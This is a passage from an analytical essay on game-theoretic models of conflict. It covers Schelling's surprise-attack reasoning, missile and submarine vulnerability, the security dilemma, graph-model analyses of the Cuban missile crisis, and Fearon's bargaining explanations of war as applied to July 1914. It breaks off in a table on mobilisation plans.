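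The model does show where engineering matters. Suppose victory is worth more than peace (*h* = 1.2), so attacking is dominant. If radar gives the victim an even chance of detecting the attack in time to fight on equal terms, a surprise attack is worth only 0.6 on average. Peace is then stable again, provided neither side's probability of attacking wrongly exceeds 0.4. A side may even gain from making its own surprise attacks less likely to work, because the enemy then has less reason to attack in self-defence. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

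Radar also makes mistakes, and these finally produce the spiral Schelling was looking for. Operators who require less evidence before sounding the alarm will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. If a false alarm can trigger a launch meant as retaliation, a side that fears attack more will make its warning system more sensitive, and so become more likely to attack by accident. The other side sees this and does the same. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems. In the symmetric case with *h* below 1, they would do best to agree to have no warning systems. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can inspect the rule the other will use to interpret radar signals.

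### Counting silos

In chapter ten, Schelling argues that a balance of terror is stable only if each side can still destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Counting weapons does not show whether each side can do so. He points out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of survival.

His arithmetic implies that a treaty allowing both sides many missiles could be safer than one allowing them few, because a country that cheated would have to build far more in secret to gain a disarming strike. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire two at each, or 800 in total, and if it has 800, three at each, or 2,400.

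This conclusion assumes one warhead per missile. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with three warheads that could each hit a different target. A country with 800 of these missiles has 2,400 warheads, so by Schelling's numbers it could cut an enemy force of 800 missiles to 100 without building any more.

The change is clearer with more accurate weapons. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos (underground concrete launchers), and each warhead destroys its target with probability 0.8. With one warhead per missile, the attacker fires all its missiles and 100 × 0.2 = 20 silos survive. With three warheads per missile, it can aim two at each silo using about 67 missiles, and 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 silos survive.

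| | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile | 0 | 20 |
| Three warheads per missile | 33 | 4 |

In the top row, a country ends up with 20 missiles if it waits for an attack and 0 if it strikes first. In the bottom row, it ends up with 4 if it waits and 33 if it strikes first. Neither side has added a missile or a silo, but there is now a strong reason to strike first.

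It is less clear whether the attack in the bottom row disarms the victim. The four surviving missiles carry twelve warheads, enough to destroy twelve cities. Four is an average, and the chance that no silo survives is below 2 per cent. If the attacker used its reserve to aim three warheads at each silo, the average would fall below one, but at least one silo would still survive more than half the time. These figures assume that each warhead's chance of success is independent of the others. If twenty silos were too strong for any warhead to break, and the attacker didn't know it, all twenty would survive however many warheads it fired. The victim might also launch its missiles in the half hour or so before the attacker's arrive, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

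"Fire at the silos" is an available move for any country with missiles that can reach them. "Disarm the enemy" is the result the country hopes for, and an analyst who lists it as a move has assumed that the missiles can destroy the enemy's weapons. Schelling lists only "attack" and "hold back", and accounts for what the weapons can do through the value of a surprise attack and the chance that it works. This seems the better practice, because readers can see those numbers and dispute them.

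### Submarines, and whether anyone can find them

Accuracy does not help against a target whose position is unknown. If the victim in the last example also has five submarines at sea, each with 16 missiles, the three-warhead attack on the silos leaves 84 missiles instead of 4, and improving the warheads makes almost no difference. Even an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine would sink all five only about one time in three.

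Schelling therefore hoped that neither side would be able to find the other's submarines. If the Soviet Union knew that its submarines were safe, it would have less reason to strike first out of fear, which would make Americans safer too. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, partly to learn how to hide its own, but he thought Americans should also hope that no such way existed. He also saw a problem for arms control, because inspectors who watch a hidden force closely enough to guarantee that it isn't preparing an attack also reveal where it is.

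Taking the disarming strike away from both sides also affects their other moves. The United States had threatened nuclear retaliation to deter Soviet attacks on its allies, but a threat of an unlimited strike is hard to make credible if the enemy can always reply in full. Schelling thought threats of limited retaliation might become more credible, because the enemy would be less likely to mistake a small strike for the start of a disarming one.

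All this depends on the submarines staying hidden. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that advances in accuracy and remote sensing were making nuclear forces much more vulnerable. Radar satellites can detect missile trucks at night and through cloud, and machine-learning software can search far more images and sound recordings than human analysts can. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, because a disarming strike faces physical obstacles and the targeted country can take countermeasures.

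The attacker has to track every submarine more or less continuously until the warheads arrive, because an occasional sighting is almost useless. In a rough calculation, a submarine travelling at 37 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle 18.5 kilometres in radius half an hour after a sighting. If one warhead destroyed any submarine within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 14 warheads to cover the circle. Six hours after the sighting, it would need nearly 2,000.

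AI could help more by reducing false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 10,000 patches of sea, and a detector picks up 99 per cent of them but also reports a submarine in 1 per cent of the empty patches. It will produce about 110 reports, of which 100 are false. Software that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 20 reports, half of them true, which is few enough for the attacker to shoot at them all. The defender could respond with decoys that raise the rate again.

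Software can't analyze a signal that never reaches the sensor, and seawater absorbs light and most radio waves over short distances, so the doubters seem to have the better case on submarines. Missile trucks are more exposed, especially in a small country with few roads. But a government that suspects its submarines are no longer safe may put its other missiles on higher alert, and by Schelling's reasoning this raises the danger whether or not the suspicion is true. If one side found a reliable way to detect submarines and kept it secret, the other side's table would be missing a column, as the Allies' table was in the hypergame of 1940.

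### Offence, defence and telling them apart

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to weapons in general in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the preparations look the same, because even a peaceful state has to arm and may feel it has to strike first. If defence is easier and the preparations look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

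Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly, since nobody can reliably defend a city against them. Jervis treated a secure ability to retaliate as equivalent to an advantage for the defence, because it makes attack pointless. Schelling had already concluded that a weapon able to kill only civilians is "profoundly defensive", since it gives its owner no reason to strike first. By the same logic, defending cities against missiles can be part of an attack. In the silo example, a missile defence that could stop only four missiles would be no use against a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived a disarming strike by its owner.

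Critics object that most weapons serve both purposes. A tank can hold a road or advance along it, and Schelling conceded that most nuclear weapons fall somewhere between the pure first-strike weapon and the pure retaliatory one. Jervis replied that the distinction doesn't have to hold for every weapon, as long as a state can choose forces that protect it without also enabling it to attack. Early submarine missiles were such forces because they were too inaccurate to destroy silos. The American Trident II, which entered service in 1990, is accurate enough to threaten silos, so other states can no longer tell from a submarine that carries it whether its owner intends to strike first or only to retaliate.

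### When one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive

Jervis used two games to describe different kinds of conflict. In a stag hunt, each side cooperates if it expects the other to, and becomes aggressive out of fear. In chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other until one swerves, a side is aggressive because it expects the other to back down. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) show how the technology and what is at stake determine which game a conflict will resemble.

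Two players divide a territory. At the first stage, each either leaves the division alone or challenges it by claiming a larger share. Each player knows only its own cost of challenging, *c*. If both challenge, there is a war, which player *i* wins with probability λ, a measure of its relative strength. If only one challenges, the other can concede the claim or fight. If it fights, the challenger's chance of winning is higher by θ, the first-mover advantage. The winner of a war takes everything, and war costs each side φ.

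The model is solved backwards. A player facing a challenge expects λ − θ − φ from fighting, so it will accept any share worth at least that much. The challenger claims everything above this minimum, and if the losses from war are large enough, the minimum is zero. Each player then only has to decide whether to challenge or stay quiet.

For example, suppose the players are equally strong, each holds half the territory, and a share *x* is worth 2*x* − *x*². Half the territory is then worth 0.75 and all of it is worth 1, so losing that half matters more than gaining the other. The table shows how much a player gains by challenging instead of staying quiet, before subtracting *c*.

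| Cost of war φ | First-mover advantage θ | Gain if the rival challenges | Gain if the rival stays quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the top row, a player whose cost of challenging is 0.3 will challenge only if it thinks the other side is likely enough to challenge. Aggression by one side therefore encourages aggression by the other, as in the stag hunt, and economists call the two sides' actions strategic complements. In the other rows, a player has most to gain from challenging when its rival does not, so aggression by one side discourages it in the other, as in chicken, and the actions are called strategic substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, for equally matched players, actions are complements only if the cost of war is low, the first-mover advantage is large, and additional land is worth less the more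 a player already has. If the players care about the territory mainly as an indivisible matter of prestige, the game resembles chicken whatever weapons they have.

A larger first-mover advantage always makes war more likely between equally matched players, but making war more damaging does not always make it less likely. When war would do fairly little damage, increasing the damage makes each side readier to concede, which tempts the other to demand more. A further increase discourages challenges only when a player would already concede everything. This complicates the case for missile defence. A system that reduces the damage its owner would suffer in a war also makes the owner less willing to give way, so the rival gains less by challenging. But a large enough reduction in damage could turn a game of chicken into a stag hunt, where looking tough frightens the rival into attacking.

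Even when nuclear war would be very costly, the game can be a stag hunt rather than chicken if the victim of an attack cannot concede. A challenge in this model is a land grab that the victim can accept without fighting, whereas Schelling's surprise attack starts a war at once. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge in a footnote that fear of such attacks could produce strategic complements even when war is very costly. Removing "concede" from the bottom row of the table confirms this. Attacking a quiet rival now means a war worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is 0.15 less than peace. A player that expects to be attacked gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it attacks as well and 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 if it waits, so attacking gains it 0.4. Each player now prefers to attack only if it expects to be attacked, so removing one move has turned chicken into a stag hunt, with the same weapons and the same cost of war.

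## The Cuban missile crisis: combining options and removing the infeasible ones

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, removing one move turned chicken into a stag hunt. An analyst who lists outcomes from memory can make a change like that without noticing. In 1971 the game theorist Nigel Howard published a way to reduce this risk, in which the analyst writes each side's options as yes-or-no questions and combines the answers to get the outcomes. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel built conflict analysis on Howard's option tables, and Hipel, Marc Kilgour and Liping Fang later developed it into the graph model for conflict resolution. The Cuban missile crisis became a favourite test case for these methods.

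In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers, the Executive Committee, debated for a week. On 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On 28 October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

### From four options to twelve outcomes

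*The graph model for conflict resolution with information-gap uncertainty in preferences* (Ben-Haim and Hipel, 2002) uses the four options that Fraser and Hipel had chosen. The United States can bomb the missile sites or blockade Cuba, and the Soviet Union can withdraw its missiles or escalate. Each side may take one, both, or neither of its options, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. "Do nothing" is not listed as a separate option because it is the same as taking neither.

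The next step is to delete the impossible combinations. Ben-Haim and Hipel assume that the Soviet Union cannot withdraw and escalate at the same time. This removes four combinations, one for each of the United States' four possible courses of action, and leaves 12.

Larger conflicts need more rules. Peng's thesis, *A Decision Support System for Conflict Resolution* (1999), describes graph-model software that lets the analyst declare options mutually exclusive, require at least one option from a set, make one option depend on another, or specify a forbidden combination. In a dispute over a coal mine near the Flathead River, a dependence rule removes every outcome in which the company builds a larger project than its licence from British Columbia allows. The licence is social technology in Salib and Goldstein's sense, and the rule assumes that the company will obey the licence.

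Peng's software also merges outcomes that are effectively the same. In a dispute over polluted groundwater at Elmira, Ontario, five options give 32 combinations. The chemical company must choose exactly one of its three options, which leaves 12. If it abandons its plant, the other parties' choices no longer matter, so the four combinations in which it does so are merged into one, leaving nine.

The analyst then ranks the outcomes for each side. Ben-Haim and Hipel do this with an ordered list of statements. The American list has nine, starting with Soviet withdrawal, no Soviet escalation, and no air strike if the Soviet Union withdraws. The better of two outcomes is the one that satisfies the first statement on which they differ. The table below converts these rankings into payoffs from 12 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American payoff first.

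| | Soviet Union keeps the missiles | Soviet Union withdraws them | Soviet Union escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US does nothing | 5, 12 | 12, 11 | 1, 1 |
| US bombs | 7, 7 | 10, 8 | 3, 3 |
| US blockades | 8, 9 | 11, 10 | 2, 2 |
| US bombs and blockades | 6, 5 | 9, 6 | 4, 4 |

The United States can move up and down a column by itself, and the Soviet Union can move along a row by itself. The graph model represents these moves as arrows between outcomes, with a separate diagram for each side. Unlike an ordinary payoff table, it can show that a move is irreversible, by using an arrow that runs in only one direction. Ben-Haim and Hipel's example is bombing, since a country can lift a blockade but can't undo the bombing of a missile site.

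### Which outcomes are stable

If every move is reversible, no cell in the table is a Nash equilibrium. The United States prefers to do nothing if the Soviet Union withdraws its missiles, but the Soviet Union prefers to keep them if the United States does nothing. The United States then prefers to blockade, and under a blockade the Soviet Union prefers to withdraw. The cells in which the Soviet Union escalates are not equilibria either, because it would always gain by stopping.

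Fraser and Hipel therefore used a less demanding test, called sequential stability. A side stays at an outcome if, for every change that would improve its position, the other side has a reply that benefits itself and leaves the first side no better off than before. The outcome is an equilibrium under this test if both sides would stay.

The historical combination of blockade and withdrawal passes. The Soviet Union has no better move. The United States could go from 11 to 12 by lifting the blockade, but the Soviet Union would then gain by keeping its missiles, leaving the United States with 5. Withdrawal with no American action also passes. The Soviet Union could go from 11 to 12 by keeping the missiles, but the United States would reply with a blockade, leaving the Soviet Union with 9.

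Ben-Haim and Hipel name a further stable outcome, in which the United States bombs and the Soviet Union withdraws. They leave it out of their table of results because they don't count outcomes involving American bombing among those the Soviet Union would regard as feasible. Working through the definition by hand shows that the outcome's stability depends on which moves the model allows. If the United States could take back the air strike and blockade instead, its payoff would rise from 10 to 11 and the Soviet Union would have no profitable reply, so the outcome would be unstable. But bombing is irreversible, so the only change the United States can make is to add a blockade, which it doesn't want. The outcome is therefore stable, and it is the model's only Nash equilibrium.

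From the starting point, where the missiles are in place and the United States has done nothing, the best American move is to blockade, and the best Soviet reply is to withdraw the missiles. The model therefore reproduces the main events in the right order.

The model explains the ending less well. In it, the United States keeps the blockade because the missiles would return if the blockade were lifted, yet the Soviet Union would not return them because the United States would blockade again. Both can be true only because the test stops after one move and one reply. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's special counsel, recalled that the committee looked further ahead. In a passage quoted by the magazine Plus, he said it asked "what the Soviet reaction would be to any possible move by the United States", then how the United States would have to react, and so on.

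The United States lifted the blockade on 20 November, and the missiles did not come back. Treating withdrawal as irreversible too is enough to produce this ending in the model, without changing the options or the rankings. This is reasonable because missiles that had crossed the Atlantic could not return quickly or secretly. The United States can then lift the blockade safely, leaving the missiles gone and no American action in force.

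### How much each option matters

The Executive Committee's early discussions favoured an air strike. If an analyst had listed only that option for the United States and kept the same rankings, six outcomes would have remained. Bombing would raise the American payoff from 5 to 7, and the Soviet Union would respond by withdrawing, which would raise the American payoff to 10. The analyst would therefore have recommended bombing and predicted that the Soviet Union would not retaliate.

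Removing the "escalate" option doesn't change which outcomes are stable. The Soviet Union ranks every outcome with escalation below every outcome without it, so it never escalates. Without that option there are eight combinations, all feasible. So deleting the infeasible combinations, which reduced the total from 16 to 12, doesn't affect the result.

Deleting the combination of withdrawal and escalation as infeasible is also hard to justify. Ben-Haim and Hipel's examples of escalation include pressure on West Berlin, attacks on American ships, bombing the southeastern United States from Cuba and firing intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union could hardly withdraw its missiles from Cuba and use them to attack Florida, but it could easily have withdrawn them and put pressure on West Berlin, a possibility that worried Kennedy throughout the crisis. If Khrushchev had preferred that to withdrawing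 quietly, the historical settlement would have been stable only if the United States had an effective reply. Whether a combination is infeasible can depend on how many different actions the analyst has grouped under one name.

Alhindi's *Option Effectiveness in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* proposes measuring an option's importance by whether the sides select it in the stable outcomes. This is useful for comparing listed options, but an option can matter without being used. For example, when the Soviet Union withdraws and the United States does nothing, the possibility of a blockade keeps the missiles from returning.

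Ben-Haim and Hipel tested the rankings instead. They swapped neighbouring statements in the American list, one pair at a time, and found that one of the eight swaps made the historical outcome unstable. In that version, once the Soviet Union withdraws, the United States dislikes having a blockade in force more than having bombed. They concluded that the Soviet Union needed an accurate idea of American preferences. It didn't have one, since Khrushchev had expected a weak response after the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

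### Votes, names and private messages

The blockade required both a navy that could control the Caribbean and a legal and diplomatic case. In traditional international law a blockade implied a state of war, so the administration called its action a "quarantine" and limited it to offensive weapons, letting food and fuel through. On 23 October the Organization of American States, a regional body that included the United States and most Latin American countries, voted without opposition to recommend that its members take measures, including armed force, to stop the weapons. The United States could not have obtained such a resolution from the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

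An analyst who thinks this vote was necessary can add the organisation to the table as a player with one option, "approve", which gives 32 combinations. Deleting those in which the Soviet Union both withdraws and escalates leaves 24, and deleting those with a blockade but no approval leaves 18. But Kennedy announced the quarantine the evening before the vote, which suggests he thought he could impose it with or without approval. If so, the vote belongs in the payoffs, because it reduced the drawbacks of a move that was already available. The limits on the quarantine are easier to classify, because stopping weapons and stopping all trade are different moves that the table combines under "blockade".

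Communication also made some moves possible. Howard's own game of the crisis gave each side only two options. The United States could bomb or blockade, and the Soviet Union could keep the missiles or withdraw them. The payoffs were those of chicken, so compromise was not a Nash equilibrium. It became stable in his analysis when each side could adopt a policy that depended on the other's, such as withdrawing the missiles if and only if the United States did not bomb. A side can gain from such a policy only if the other side learns of it in time.

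Some offers also had to be private. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of Kennedy's strategy, points out that any public demand for the removal of the missiles from Cuba would put Khrushchev's prestige at stake. Kennedy faced a similar problem when Khrushchev publicly demanded on 27 October that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, because a public trade would have looked like giving up an ally's defences under threat. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone within months as long as the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. An open trade would have involved the same missiles, but the president was willing to make only a secret one, which required a private channel.

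### What the four options leave out

The table has no option for this promise or for the public American pledge not to invade Cuba. Ben-Haim and Hipel write that the Soviet Union might need "some enticement or side-payment" to withdraw without a blockade, but they give the United States no option to offer one.

The omission matters because the model assumes that the Soviet Union would rather withdraw than keep its missiles under a blockade. These outcomes are next to each other in the Soviet ranking, with payoffs of 10 and 9. If their order is reversed, the blockade with the missiles still in Cuba becomes a Nash equilibrium, and the crisis ends in deadlock. Promises might then be needed to get the missiles out, but a table that omits promises cannot be used to test this.

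The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev had already decided to give way when Dobrynin's report of the Jupiter promise reached the Soviet leadership on 28 October. But he already knew of the public no-invasion pledge by then. The Jupiter promise may therefore have mattered less than its secrecy suggests, while leaving the pledge out of the model remains a serious omission.

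Fraser and Hipel had some excuse for leaving out the Jupiter missiles. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, played down the deal to remove them, and Sorensen admitted only in 1989 that he had edited the book to conceal how explicit the deal was. Ben-Haim and Hipel no longer had that excuse when they used the same four options in 2002.

The Soviet force in Cuba also had roughly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads for use against invading troops or ships. American leaders did not know about them during the crisis, and most American participants learned of them only in the 1990s. An invasion, which the Executive Committee thought likely to follow an air strike, could therefore have become a nuclear war on the beaches. The table includes neither the invasion nor these weapons. Because only the Soviet leaders knew about the warheads, a model of what each side perceived would be a hypergame.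 A cautious American staff could still have listed the possibility, because in the last days of the crisis reconnaissance aircraft photographed short-range rocket launchers that could fire nuclear warheads.

Treating the Soviet Union as one player hides another danger, that its forces might escalate without orders. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 aircraft without permission from Moscow. In the table, escalation happens only if the Soviet Union chooses it, which it never does. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories tend to see the crisis less as an American victory and more as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as brinkmanship, in which a side applies pressure by allowing the risk of disaster to grow, so it can represent a war that neither government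 chooses.

Ben-Haim and Hipel leave out Cuba because it had no real power over the United States or the Soviet Union. Fidel Castro could not stop the missiles from leaving, but he refused to admit the inspectors who were to verify their removal, and he resisted the return of Soviet bombers that Washington also wanted gone. These disputes helped keep the quarantine in force for more than three weeks after Khrushchev gave way. Leaving Cuba out is reasonable in a model of why the missiles left, but not in one of how long the crisis lasted.

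### The case for small tables

Each added option doubles the number of combinations. The largest model that Peng tested, of a dispute over trade in services, had six players and 20 options. It started with 1,048,576 combinations and still had 184,320 outcomes after the deletions. A personal computer of the late 1990s could test these for stability in about 70 minutes. A reader can check the 12 Cuban outcomes by hand, but nobody could look through 184,320 for a ranking that made no sense.

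Peng also argues that organising non-numerical information is one of the hardest parts of studying a conflict, and that analysts often learn a good deal from building the model before they calculate anything. O'Neill reports that the inventors of these methods thought rankings were simple enough to use on real problems, where analysts rarely have reliable numerical payoffs.

O'Neill doubted that such conflicts needed new definitions of stability, and the Cuban table supports his view. Suppose the United States moves once and the Soviet Union replies after seeing the move. The Soviet Union keeps its missiles if the United States does nothing and withdraws them otherwise. The four American choices are therefore worth 5, 10, 11 and 9, and the United States chooses the blockade, which has the highest value. Reasoning backward from the Soviet reply gives the same answer as sequential stability,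 and the option table is useful with either method. Zagare and Slantchev report that game theorists generally adopted a version of backward reasoning called subgame perfect equilibrium, and that Fraser and Hipel's approach did not become standard.

Small tables are easiest to defend for Kennedy's first-week choice between bombing and a blockade. Four options are too few for the bargaining of the last weekend, and adding the missing ones would take little extra work. Including the Jupiter promise would give 24 feasible outcomes, and including the no-invasion pledge as well would give 48. Ben-Haim and Hipel suggest that analysts could examine uncertainty about the options in the same way as uncertainty about the rankings. For Cuba, that would mean adding and removing options one at a time. Bombing is the model's recommended option when the blockade is missing, which shows how much such a test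 can reveal.

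## July 1914: mobilisation, bargaining and war as a single move

An analyst of the Cuban crisis can keep adding options to the table. One of the best-known models of war goes in the other direction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two states only three moves between them, which are to make an offer, to accept it and to fight. Everything in an inventory of technology, from rifles to railways, goes into the probability that one side would win and the cost of war to each.

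Fearon often takes examples from July 1914. The crisis is a hard test for such a short list of moves because leaders spent days arguing over mobilisation, which is not on the list. Mobilising meant calling up reservists and sending them by rail to the frontier, a step between a threat and an attack.

The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany secretly backed Austrian plans to crush Serbia, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops invaded Belgium.

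### A range of deals

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and A would win a war for all of it with probability *p*. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are what each side loses by fighting, whoever wins. If *p* is 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The range is 0.2 wide because a war would destroy 0.2. Making one side stronger moves the range without closing it, so if *p* were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1.

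The costs of war depend on more than technology, because Fearon measures them relative to the value of the prize. The same casualties therefore count for less when a government wants the territory more.

Since some deal is always better than war for both sides, a government's expected gain from fighting is not enough to explain why it fought. Fearon thinks two explanations hold up: either the states have private information and reasons to lie about it, or a deal better than war fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it, which is a commitment problem. He is less convinced by the explanation that some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Convention made that unworkable, so the states lacked the social technology to divide the prize. A coin toss could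 also settle such a dispute, but Robert Powell objected in 2006 that the loser may be unable to commit to respecting the result (noted in Baliga and Sjöström, *Causes of War*, 2024).

### When it pays to strike first

Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. Attacking first is then worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to A, so A demands at least that much. It is worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to B, so B concedes at most 0.55. Together they need 1.1 out of a prize of 1, so no deal can remove both sides' incentive to attack first. Some deals would still leave both better off than war, because only one side can strike first, but neither can trust the other to keep them. This happens whenever the first-strike advantage (here 0.3) exceeds the combined costs of war (here 0.2). Accurate warheads created the same problem for missile silos.

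The phrase "favours the attacker" is too vague here, because Fearon shows that the commitment problem arises only if attacking improves the odds of winning. An invention that only reduces the attacker's losses from war narrows the bargaining range without closing it. An invention that replaces stalemates with total victories and total defeats can widen the range, since governments that care most about survival will find war less attractive.

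Many writers have explained the outbreak of war in 1914 by the advantage of striking first. Baliga and Sjöström quote Fred Iklé's view that each power mobilised and attacked mainly for fear that waiting would let the enemy strike a decisive blow. Fearon doubts this explanation because the same states had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July, which they could hardly have done if no deal had been safe from a first strike. He adds that leaders began to worry about the first strike only late in the crisis, and that its political drawbacks weighed against it to the end. He thinks the perceived advantage narrowed the range of deals both sides would accept, so that a few aggressive steps were enough to commit them to war.

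Fearon's argument works against the extreme case, but Baliga and Sjöström describe a milder one. Each side would rather have peace, but there is a small chance that the other is determined to attack. The states that mind war least attack out of fear of the determined ones, states that mind it slightly more attack out of fear of those, and so on. The same weapons can then be safe in June and dangerous at the end of July, because each side's estimate of the other has changed. Fearon thinks that two states in this position could simply talk to each other. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, talk and costly signals can help, but in general only a binding treaty removes the danger.

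The leaders may also have been wrong about which side the technology favoured. Stephen Van Evera argued in 1984 that Europe's armies had embraced a "cult of the offensive", although machine guns, barbed wire and railways behind the front helped the defender. Suppose A's chance of winning was really 0.55 if it attacked first and 0.65 if B did. A would then have settled for 0.45 and B would have conceded up to 0.75, leaving a bargaining range of 0.3 where the leaders saw none. Keir Lieber replied in 2007 that German planners understood the strength of the defence and feared a long war, which would mean they had some other reason to take the risk.

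### What each side hides

Private information can cause war even when neither side gains by striking first. Suppose *p* is again 0.6 and war would cost A 0.1, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 0.3, which has probability 0.55, or 0.1. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B accepts if the two are equally good. B will accept a demand of 0.7 whatever its cost, but will accept 0.9 only if its cost is high. Demanding 0.9 is therefore worth 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.72 to A on average. This is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9, and war follows with probability 0.45. If war would cost A 0.2, demanding 0.9 would be worth only 0.675, and A would demand 0.7.

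A could ask B what war would cost it, but B would claim the low cost whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that costless announcements do not change the risk of war in this kind of game, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random.

On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little difference in Berlin because leaders there knew that Russia had reason to say this even if it did not mean to fight. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

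The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also concealed his intentions. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because the question would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

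A state can also hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its war plan would have spoiled it. But Fearon gives a reason to doubt that this mechanism is common. A leader whose enemy refuses to back down ought to conclude that the enemy is stronger than expected, and Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader had reasoned this way during a crisis.

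Such a model is also limited in what it can explain. In the example, the most definite result it gives is a 45 per cent chance of war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A rival who is getting stronger

Shifting power can also create a commitment problem. Suppose the states divide the prize again in every period, and each values a share next period at 0.9 times the same share now, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. A would win a war with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 from the next period on. War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

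If B attacks now, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. If it waits, A will use its new strength to demand 0.8 of the prize in every later period, since B would rather accept 0.2 than fight at those odds. Even if A gives B the whole prize today, B gets only 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. B therefore attacks, although a permanent split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would leave both better off than war. A has an incentive to promise that split now and break the promise once it is stronger. As Fearon stresses, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack.

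The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.4 to 0.7 in six steps of 0.05, one per period, A could keep the peace through concessions, though it would have to leave B 95 per cent of the prize in the first period. Powell argued in 2006 that large, fast shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. Surprise attacks and the handover of a strategic hill, for example, both shift power suddenly. The rising state can sometimes benefit by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic custom of "compensation" as a way of doing this, since a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

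Russia was the rising power in 1914. It was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western frontier, and German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise was not worth proposing because it would have been plainly unenforceable. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the 1914 war because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stand aside. Fear of Russian growth therefore made them readier to risk war but probably did not cause it alone.

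### Mobilise and wait

The model has no move between accepting and fighting, and historians disagree about whether the leaders of 1914 had one. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that governments mobilised to frighten one another and that railway timetables then led them into a general war that none had planned. Mobilisation moved millions of men on thousands of trains, and military staffs believed that any change to the schedule would leave the army in confusion.

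The plans differed in what they required after the trains had arrived.

| | What general mobilisation involved | Could the army then wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Assembling against Germany and Austria-Hungary | Yes, for weeks |
| France | Assembling near the eastern frontier | Yes, and the government kept its troops about ten kilometres back |
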